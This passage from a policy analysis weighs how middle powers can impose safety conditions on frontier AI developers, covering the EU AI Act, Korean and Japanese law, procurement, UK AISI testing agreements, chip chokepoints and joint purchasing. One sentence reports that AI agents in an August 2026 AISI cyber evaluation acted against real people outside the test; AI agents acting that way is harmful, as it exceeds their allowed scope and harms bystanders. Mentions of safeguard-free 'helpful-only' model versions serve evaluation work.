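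These criticisms weaken the EU's hopes of setting rules for the world more than they weaken the case for a middle power setting conditions on market entry. A country that wants developers to test for biological risks can adopt that requirement without copying the rest of the EU's very long law.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about a 2021 draft that contained no rules for general-purpose models, and most of the later debate concerned AI in specific uses such as hiring. The final Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and this is the part that applies directly to frontier developers.

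The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes a developer that sells only a finished chatbot. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own product and offers that product in the EU. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act does not cover research models that have not yet reached the market, although whether it covers models that a company uses only internally is open to dispute.

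Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before entering the market. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why, according to RGPD's guide to *Article 54*. This gives the regulator someone within its jurisdiction to question. A company like Clearview might not appoint anyone. This is less of a problem with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have subsidiaries in Dublin.

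Every provider has four main duties, which are set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
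- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements if they release the model under a free licence and publish the other required information. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to carry "systemic risk".

A model normally falls into that class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the *EU AI Act*. That is ten times the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. The provider must tell the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. It must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it do harm (adversarial testing), and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The risks it must consider include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks,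 harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Act does not spell out how to test for loss of control, but a Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act until the EU has formal technical standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not. The Code is voluntary in a fairly narrow sense, because a company that stays out still has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Christoph notes that such a company can also expect more requests for information.

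### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A package of amendments adopted in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the Commission's power to enforce these duties.

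Christoph describes three steps of increasing severity. First, the AI Office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Finally, it can ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Office can demand that a provider reduce risks only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This could be a useful way to get a promise more specific than anything in the Act.

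The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, applies the same limit to refusing to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for those offences. Under that text, a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by withholding a bad test result.

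The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before selling a model, although The Next Web describes a power to evaluate models "before regional release". Unlike a drug company, which has to wait for a regulator's approval, an AI developer can launch once it believes that it has met its duties. The AI Office can object afterwards, but by then a dangerous open-weight model may be on thousands of hard drives.

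The AI Office has also indicated that it will be patient. In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls technical discussions with the companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when those discussions fail. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, and although it imposed no fines in the first year, other platforms began to take the law more seriously. He doubts that the AI Office can easily repeat that, because it has fewer people and less experience.

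### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also applies to foreign AI that affects users or markets in Korea. A foreign company with no office there must appoint a domestic agent to answer the government's questions and deal with safety reports if it passes any one of three thresholds. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists these as total revenue above 1 trillion won in the previous year, revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily users in Korea over three months. The US International Trade Administration converts the first two to $662 million and $6.6 million.

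This resembles the European representative in form, but the penalties are very different. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, which adds that the government will fine only companies that ignore an order to correct a problem. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim reads the Act slightly differently, and says that companies can also be fined for failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. Hamamoto (2026) says that they can be fined for failing to appoint an agent too, and mentions a one-year grace period. For a company with just enough AI revenue to need an agent, the maximum fine is about 0.3% of that revenue.

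The safety duties for the most powerful models apply only above a threshold of computing used in training. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model anywhere reached it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the framework "largely an empty shell". That is a little harsh, because the science ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, and suspension would cost a company with millions of Korean subscribers far more than the fine. The ministry can send the order to the company's domestic agent. A future government could also raise the fines without rebuilding the rest of the system.

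Japan has chosen a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. It gives companies duties but sets no penalties, and aims to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The Act does not specify whether it applies abroad. The responsible minister told parliament that foreign companies have to comply too, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), and the government said it would give guidance to companies involved in malicious uses of AI or publicly name harmful services. A public warning could be quite costly for a company that sells to cautious Japanese banks, but it would matter much less to one whose users want the features the government dislikes.

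The two laws also offer mixed evidence for the de jure Brussels effect. Korea passed a broad AI law that resembles the EU's, with a local agent requirement and extra duties for the largest models, but without the large fines. Japan studied the same European example and chose a different approach.

### Governments as customers

A government can also set conditions as a buyer. It might refuse to use a model in its tax office or hospitals unless the developer shares its safety tests, reports incidents within a few days and lets an auditor check its security. The government can write these terms into the contract and stop paying if the company breaks them.

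Japan's new AI law provides for guidelines on government procurement of AI, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. Since 2020, Japan has also run a scheme called ISMAP, under which its agencies generally buy cloud services from a list of those that have passed a security audit. Amazon and Google both went through the audit to get on the list. A country whose AI law has no penalties can therefore still set conditions on the AI its government buys.

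Procurement gives governments limited leverage because ministries are a small part of most AI companies' business. A supplier can also meet their demands with a separate product, as Amazon does for the American government with isolated data centres. A ministry that already depends on one model cannot easily threaten to leave. Procurement works best for information that the company has already produced, such as test reports and incident records, because sharing it costs so little that even a modest contract makes it worthwhile. Hospitals, banks and universities could ask for the same terms, and many would probably welcome a standard contract to copy.

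### Staying or leaving: an illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a country brings a developer $100 million a year in revenue, and the developer keeps half of it after paying for the computers and staff that serve customers there. (Siegmann and Anderljung cite an investors' estimate of 50–60% for the average AI company's margin.) If the country's government then passes rules that cost $200 million a year to meet, the developer leaves, because complying would cost more than the $50 million it keeps.

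Now suppose ten such countries adopt a shared rulebook, and a single set of tests and documents satisfies all of them. The ten markets together yield $500 million in profit. Compliance still costs $200 million, so the developer is $300 million better off if it stays. It would break even with four countries.

The saving depends on all ten governments using the same rulebook. If each added a local requirement costing $35 million, the total cost would rise to $550 million and the developer would leave all ten markets. Governments can avoid this by accepting one another's checks. New Zealand, for example, accepts certain products with the EU's safety mark without retesting them. For AI, a middle power could ask a developer for the documents it has already prepared for Brussels, at almost no extra cost. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also allow the Commission to share such material with foreign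 regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

If countries enforce the rules with fines, the developer has a third option, which is to stay and break the rules. Suppose the developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and, in any year, a 50% chance of having to pay a fine of 3% of that turnover, or $600 million. In the second column, the ten countries act as one regulator and impose a single fine.

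| Yearly result for the developer | One country | Ten countries, one rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | –$150 million | +$300 million |
| Stay and break the rules | –$250 million | +$200 million |
| Leave | $0 | $0 |

In the group of ten, the fine makes compliance the developer's best choice as long as the chance of having to pay it is above one in three. In the single country, the fine only makes cheating worse than leaving. If the fine were the Korean maximum of about $20,000, a developer in the single country would earn almost $50 million by staying and ignoring the rules until the ministry suspended the service. Suspension would cost it that $50 million a year, still less than the cost of compliance. No penalty can make a company spend $200 million to keep a market worth $50 million, because it can always leave. A small country acting alone therefore has to choose rules that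 cost less to follow than its market is worth.

A developer may also stay in an unprofitable market if it expects other countries to copy the rule, because the money it spends on compliance now will give it access to their markets later. Once it has paid, it may lobby for the rule elsewhere so that its competitors have to pay too. Siegmann and Anderljung describe such lobbying as one route to the de jure effect, and note that some large technology companies called for an American version of the GDPR after it passed in Europe. They found only one EU law, a scheme for environmental audits, that had clearly spread this way.

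A developer might also leave a profitable market to discourage imitation. Suppose the same rule in its home country would cost it $500 million a year, mostly in delayed releases, and staying in the group of ten is worth $300 million. The developer would gain by leaving only if its departure reduced the chance of the home country copying the rule by more than 60 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one departure, which might just as easily make foreign politicians more determined. Threatening to leave would cost the developer much less, and ministers cannot see its accounts, so they may believe the threat.

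## The case for testing agreements with the companies

A developer that would rather leave a country's market than obey its rules may still let that country's experts test its models, because good testers offer it something in return. Under a testing agreement, usually voluntary, a company gives access to a model to a safety institute, a government body that examines what the model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. The best known safety institute outside the United States and China is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). British law doesn't require developers to cooperate with AISI, but it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the science and technology department that runs it.

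### What each side gains

The company gains expertise that it would struggle to hire. OpenAI can recruit biologists and hackers, but much of what governments know about weapons programmes and hostile intelligence services is secret. Officials with security clearance can design tests using that knowledge without revealing it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses when OpenAI let it attack the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI used the findings to improve its protections.

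A company that agrees to testing also gains credibility. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its warning about the model's hacking abilities also served to advertise the model. AISI then tested the model and confirmed the claim. Kendall (2026), then technology secretary, said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that the institute's analysis was reported around the world. A bank deciding whether to spend money on its defences had more reason to believe a government's testers than the company selling the model.

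A testing agreement lets a government learn about models that no company under its control can build, and it can take effect quickly. Anthropic gave Britain's AISI an unreleased model in June 2024, about seven months after the institute opened, whereas the EU took more than five years to get from a draft AI Act to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Washington also has little to object to, since a testing agreement imposes no fines or foreign rules. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart even jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that AISI can act as an honest broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

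### From Bletchley to Seoul

The approach dates from the summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed there to voluntary safety testing, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. Sunak had already given £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which he turned into the institute. By April 2024 most of the companies had reportedly not yet shown the institute an unreleased model, and nobody could require them to do so.

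At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, as well as American, European, Korean and Emirati ones.

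The Seoul commitments were weaker on outside testing. Companies agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and they listed the evaluators as independent third parties, their home governments, and other bodies those governments considered suitable. On a strict reading, a foreign government's institute needed approval from the company's home government. This requirement hardly mattered while Washington was encouraging companies to work with AISI, but it had become important by September 2026.

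### What AISI has to work with

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the spring of 2026, and DSIT reports that AISI has secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind is another. In 2025 AISI put its funding at about £66 million a year, and Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It recruits good people even though it pays less than the companies do. Institutes in several other countries use its free testing software, Inspect.

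HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced further funding for security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million across four security programmes, although £130 million of that goes to two cyber-defence schemes. The plan also includes a new biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to it. The contribution is welcome, but a government that accepts such help from the companies it tests may find it harder to publish something they dislike.

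Few middle powers could match this. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million for five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. That is CA$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual funding. It can pay for a competent research group, but a developer probably wouldn't delay its own work to accommodate that group.

### What the agreements provide

The British government has published memoranda with several developers. They cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services and science, and their passages on security are short. The table compares two of these memoranda with the American agreements as the US standards agency NIST described them in May 2026.

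| | UK and Google DeepMind | UK and OpenAI | US and several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Frontier models", undefined | Not specified | Frontier models, including some that remain unreleased |
| When | Not specified | Not specified | Before and after release |
| Depth of access | "Priority technical access" | A possible programme for sharing technical information | Often versions with reduced or no safeguards |
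| Who sees the results | Not specified | Not specified | Experts from across the US government may take part |
| Power to delay a release | None | None | None mentioned |

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is the firmer of the two British texts. It runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028, and Google DeepMind commits in it to providing the access. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* states only that cooperation "may include" an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI. Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

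Demis Hassabis signed Britain's memorandum with Google for the London laboratory, but the party to it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The two sides also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government contracts, so Britain gave up an obvious way to reward a company for cooperating. Such clauses sensibly protect public purchasing from favouritism, but they leave a ministry with little to offer a company or withhold from it.

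Testers have often had deeper access than these texts provide for. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. For some tests, OpenAI also provided "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the public version refuses to help with a pathogen, testers learn that the safeguard worked but not how much help the model could have given. The helpful-only version lets them assess how much harm would follow if the safeguard failed, or if someone stole the weights and removed it.

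The detailed terms of this access are mostly not public. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps instructions for attacking a model away from people who would use them. But it also means that Parliament cannot easily tell whether a company has given AISI less time than it did for the previous model. AISI has described its work as a second check and left release decisions to the developers. The most it can do about a release is warn the company privately, advise ministers, and publish its findings.

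### The American agreements and the rest

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The institute added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations and says the agreements also support testing in classified environments. The institute was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government documents, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

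These agreements are also voluntary, but a developer takes a bigger risk by refusing its home government than by refusing Britain. The US government can restrict the developer's exports and cancel its defence contracts. British ministers can't make comparable threats, so AISI relies more on the quality of its work to persuade developers to cooperate.

Among the other governments, only the EU has a legal right to demand access, through the AI Office, but it does not routinely get access early. Britain has had early access without a legal right to it.

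Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have neither, as far as public announcements show. Their institutes work mainly on research, guidance and testing methods. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but it covered cooperation on evaluation methods, not a right to see each new model before release. Singapore's institute has specialised in testing complete products, such as a bank's chatbot, and France's has advised evaluators on what to do first when they lack time, computers and staff. A small institute can do this useful work without special help from the companies, but a government cannot learn from it what the next model will be able to do.

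### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of a statement governments issued at the Seoul summit six months earlier. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, that statement left each government to decide what its institute should do.

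The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted at its launch committed the founding members to helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggesting ways of reducing harm. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development, and emphasizes public trust and the adoption of AI. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, point out that AISI had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and CAISI had removed the word altogether. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay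 in the network, but it also moved the network further from being able to hold companies to norms.

Members do test models together, within limits. In the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1, and a larger group later tested two other models in ten languages. All three were open-weight, so no institute had to share anything confidential. The exercises were meant to compare methods, because two competent teams can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more time or better instructions. The network's first guidance document, which members completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers such problems, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

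The network's published plans do not provide for members to share findings on unreleased models, and an institute that has promised a developer confidentiality could hardly pass its results to nine other governments. The Canadian institute wrote a paper for the same meeting on how much evaluators should disclose. It favoured disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons and successful ways round a model's safeguards. Kenya can therefore learn from AISI how to run a good test, but it has no right to see AISI's findings on the latest Claude model.

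Two governments can work together more closely by signing an agreement. Under a 2026 memorandum, the British and Australian institutes will share insights on AI capabilities and do joint research, and may exchange staff, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*.

### What a company can refuse

In early September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra but not Anthropic's new Claude Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic's memorandum with Britain was voluntary, so the company had broken no obligation and faced no penalty. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

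Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The administration reversed the policy in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the return of access. A testing agreement is meant to let a middle power deal with a company directly, without going through its home state. Here the home state interrupted the arrangement with a request and did not need a statute.

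Even if nobody interferes, the company decides which model to hand over and when. It can offer a nearly finished version three days before launch, when any serious finding would be expensive to act on. It can submit the model it plans to sell and keep back a stronger one that its own researchers are using. The testers also know that a harsh public report might lose them access to the next model, so they may soften their language without being asked. A regulator with legal powers also has to get along with the companies it supervises, but it keeps its access if the relationship sours.

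The institute itself can give companies a reason to hesitate. In August 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people outside the test, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened security (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Whether a habit can become a rule

Supporters have a good answer to some of these objections, which is that each test makes the next refusal more noticeable. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and within about a week the *Financial Times* and the trade press were reporting that AISI had not seen it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote of fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. There would have been no story if Anthropic had not submitted its earlier models.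 Headlines like these hurt a company that sells itself as careful, though the harm is hard to measure.

However, the pressure is strongest on the companies that have cooperated most. A company that has never given AISI access attracts little attention when it releases another untested model. The pressure also did not get Mythos 5.1 to the testers before the model went to its first users. The bad publicity or lobbying from London might have contributed to the American reversal, but no public evidence shows whether either did.

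Governments can also turn voluntary practice into law later. By then, officials know which tests are useful, and the companies have less reason to fight the law because they have already paid for the staff and procedures. Something like this happened with the Seoul commitments. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like the ones they had promised in Seoul, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for them as well. The AI Security Institute is preparing for a similar step. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not want to impose requirements but hopes to develop practices with the companies that could later inform formal standards.

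Britain's own record is less encouraging. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding. Two years later there was still no such law. The success of the agreements may have weakened the case for one, since ministers could point to the access they already had and avoid a quarrel with the companies and Washington. The loss of access in September made that argument harder to sustain. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

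### The plan to work with other middle powers

On 28 April 2026, Kendall proposed that Britain work more closely with other middle powers on AI. Reuters named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security. Kendall wanted the countries to invest jointly in parts of the AI industry where they had an advantage, and to combine their work on security. She insisted that this did not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. The first concrete step was the guidance on testing that the network produced in July.

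So far the plan shares AISI's skills more than its access to models, which is scarcer. If ten institutes each wanted two weeks with a new model, one after another, a developer would have to hold it back for 20 weeks. No company would accept that while its rivals release a model every couple of months. A joint team with staff from several countries would need only one set of arrangements, and a developer that refused it would offend all of those governments. But the developer would have to trust more governments with its secrets, and the White House, which was reluctant to let even Britain test first, might object.

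Staff exchanges are a more modest way to begin. If the developer agreed, an Australian engineer on secondment to AISI could help test a model that the Australian government has no agreement to access, and would return home knowing how to run such a test.

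## The case for gaining bargaining power first

When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI, Britain had some of the best testers in the world but little to bargain with. Supporters of gaining bargaining power first think that every other approach eventually runs into this problem, because a rule has little effect if nobody has a reason to obey it. South Korea can write sensible duties for frontier developers, but it can fine an offender only about $20,000. Canada can draft a standard for the G7, but the United States can decline to adopt it. On this view, a middle power should first acquire something that the companies or their home governments need and cannot easily get elsewhere. It can then write rules and impose consequences for ignoring them.

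Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises middle powers to negotiate as early as they can, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. He also thinks the EU's large market has begun to lose its long-standing power to make technology companies accept costly rules. If he is right, a country that puts its political effort into rules now may have less bargaining power to enforce them in 2030.

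Most people who make this case, however, want leverage to guarantee access to the best models and a share of the income from AI. They say much less about how developers test or secure their models. Bargaining for access and income can compete with bargaining for safety. If Japan offers Washington a concession in return for access to models, it cannot offer the same concession later for safety tests, so it would have to ask for both at once.

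### Chokepoints in chipmaking

A chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that others cannot quickly take over. Several of the most important are in middle powers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make the processors that Nvidia designs. South Korean companies lead in the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and Japan supplies wafers, chemicals and production equipment.

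Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries look for niches like these and concentrate their investment on one or two. They should also be able to block foreign takeovers of important companies. Chatham House now calls Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain, though many people there took it at the time as a compliment to the country's AI industry. If DeepMind had stayed British and still reached the frontier, Britain would be the home state of a frontier developer, but DeepMind might not have reached it without Google's money and computers.

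Leicht's idea of a bottleneck is broader and includes robots, industrial data, and factories that can turn an AI system's vaccine design into doses. He thinks that if AI makes every factory several times more productive, the United States will want allies with a lot of factories, and Germany and Japan can ask for something in return. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly suggests that democratic middle powers use America's need for allies against China as leverage, but admits that securing lasting access in return is hard.

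A country without a chokepoint cannot get one quickly. TSMC has been operating since 1987. According to Brookings, Japan's Noetra project has the backing of 44 companies and organisations but is not expected to have its main model for robots until around fiscal year 2030. That is too late for a government worried about the models of 2027.

### What would happen if a country used one

Suppose the Dutch government wanted OpenAI to let European experts test its models before OpenAI's own staff used them, and threatened to stop ASML's exports until OpenAI agreed. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, which supply Nvidia, which supplies the cloud companies that rent computers to OpenAI. If exports stopped, the machines already in Taiwan would keep printing chips, at least until they needed parts or repairs. OpenAI might not notice for a year or more, while ASML would lose sales at once. Later,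 the chip shortage would also hit makers of phones, cars and medical equipment, many of them European.

A South Korean ban on memory exports would work faster, because Nvidia needs new memory for every processor it ships. It would also hurt two of South Korea's largest companies and give their American competitor, Micron, a reason to expand. The countries with the most powerful chokepoints are among those least able to risk a serious quarrel with the United States. Taiwan could do the most damage, but it relies on the United States for its defence against China. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands is in NATO.

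The US government can also use its foreign direct product rules to control certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, including, as Brookings notes, some chipmaking equipment. These rules let Washington forbid a sale but not order ASML to make one, so the Dutch government could still refuse an export licence. But the United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines, including a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego.

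A government could avoid some of the collateral damage by attaching conditions to exports instead of stopping them. The United States already puts conditions on end use in its export controls. South Korea might license exports of memory chips to Nvidia on the condition that Nvidia sells the finished processors only to data centres that meet a security standard. Nvidia would have to pass the condition on to its customers, and someone would have to check that they complied, but the condition would at least apply to the companies whose conduct South Korea wanted to change.

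No middle power is publicly known to have used a chokepoint to change how an AI company tests, secures or releases its models. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but largely at Washington's urging, to slow China's chip industry. Two other cases give some idea of what such pressure can achieve.

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed substitutes, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 as part of a wider reconciliation. China had more success in October 2025, when it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals required for many high-technology products. Within about three weeks, China had agreed to suspend the controls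 for a year, and the United States had agreed to suspend a rule that extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A chokepoint can evidently change American policy, but China could withstand retaliation far better than the Netherlands.

Brookings opposes using these positions as threats, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers should try to avoid. It would rather have each side know how much it depends on the other, so that both act with restraint. That is sensible advice for a country that wants to keep its access to AI, but less useful to one that wants a company to do something new, since restraint mostly preserves existing arrangements.

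### A shared frontier model

A group of middle powers could also build a frontier model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for sharing the cost of training, which is high but doesn't grow with the number of users, as the cost of running the model does. Countries could train one model together, and each could then run its own copy on its own computers and under its own laws. They could train the model without sending their data abroad by using a technique called federated learning. The essay cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as examples of countries achieving together what none could afford alone.

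According to the essay, 87 of the world's 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent those countries can draw on, because it includes people who have left and may not return, such as a French researcher settled in California.

In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. His figure covers a whole enterprise, including data centres, staff and perhaps three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. The OECD.AI essay's forecast of several billion dollars within a few years covers only training. Leicht thinks that Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford the project between them, but that no finance ministry would agree to pay because it would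 have no clear customers and the United States could obstruct it.

Washington could obstruct the project by refusing to export the chips. It could also restrict access to American coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming at frontier developers, which would slow the project from its first day. Or it could retaliate on something unrelated, such as tariffs or intelligence about Ukraine. Leicht sees no clever AI policy that would solve this last problem. A coalition would already need considerable bargaining power to build a shared model, which makes building one an odd way to gain that power.

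Supporters hope that better ideas can make up for fewer chips. The OECD.AI essay cites DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the leading models at lower cost. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, replies that more computing power also speeds up the search for new methods, and that the large American developers have introduced several new methods while keeping their lead. The evidence so far supports Leicht, since no developer outside the United States and China has reached the frontier this way.

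Actual projects are much smaller. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory with initial funding of a little over €1 billion. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, or 0.4% of Leicht's three million. The laboratory is meant for long-term research beyond today's language models, so it may succeed without ever competing with OpenAI, but it will not give Europe a replacement for OpenAI's models in the meantime.

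If a shared model did succeed, it would help with norms indirectly. The members would still have no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco, but they could block an American model and their hospitals and banks would still have a comparable one. A public laboratory that tested its models thoroughly and kept up with the companies would also weaken their claim that thorough testing takes too long. But governments that had borrowed $500 billion to catch up would be under heavy pressure to skip the tests themselves.

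### Common terms for importing AI

Leicht would rather have middle powers buy frontier AI on better terms. *Import Imperatives* describes three risks, each worse than the last, for a country that relies on a foreign supplier. The supplier may raise its prices or offer a weaker product. It may ration computing power, as oil producers limit output, perhaps to keep the chips for its own training runs. Or it may cut the country off altogether.

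To guard against high prices, Leicht recommends software that lets a government or company switch easily between models. He recommends guarding against rationing by buying from data centres in several countries and keeping some computing power at home. No measure fully protects against a cut-off, but a government can run its most sensitive systems on secure domestic computers and keep a slightly weaker developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback for several allies. He wants governments to put much of this into long-term framework agreements with the developers. These agreements would also set conditions for the private companies that buy from the developers.

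The agreements that set these supply terms could also include the conduct terms that a ministry can set as a buyer, and could give a national safety institute early access to new models. Contracts may also be easier to enforce abroad than fines. Under the New York Convention of 1958, American courts generally enforce the decisions of foreign arbitrators in commercial disputes. If a contract specified damages for each breach and sent disputes to arbitration, a middle power could collect those damages in California.

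Having a fallback model also helps a country hold companies to norms, because a ministry that can quickly move its work to another model can credibly threaten to leave its current provider. The ability to switch is a modest form of bargaining power that a country can acquire by itself, fairly cheaply, and without provoking anyone.

To win larger concessions, countries would have to buy together. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, according to Brookings, and only a small part of that goes to AI. If governments promised a fixed share of their AI spending to developers that accepted common terms, their combined business would be worth far more to a developer than any one ministry's. The developer would also avoid negotiating 20 different contracts, just as a shared rulebook would spare it from meeting 20 sets of rules.

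### Brokers between the two powers

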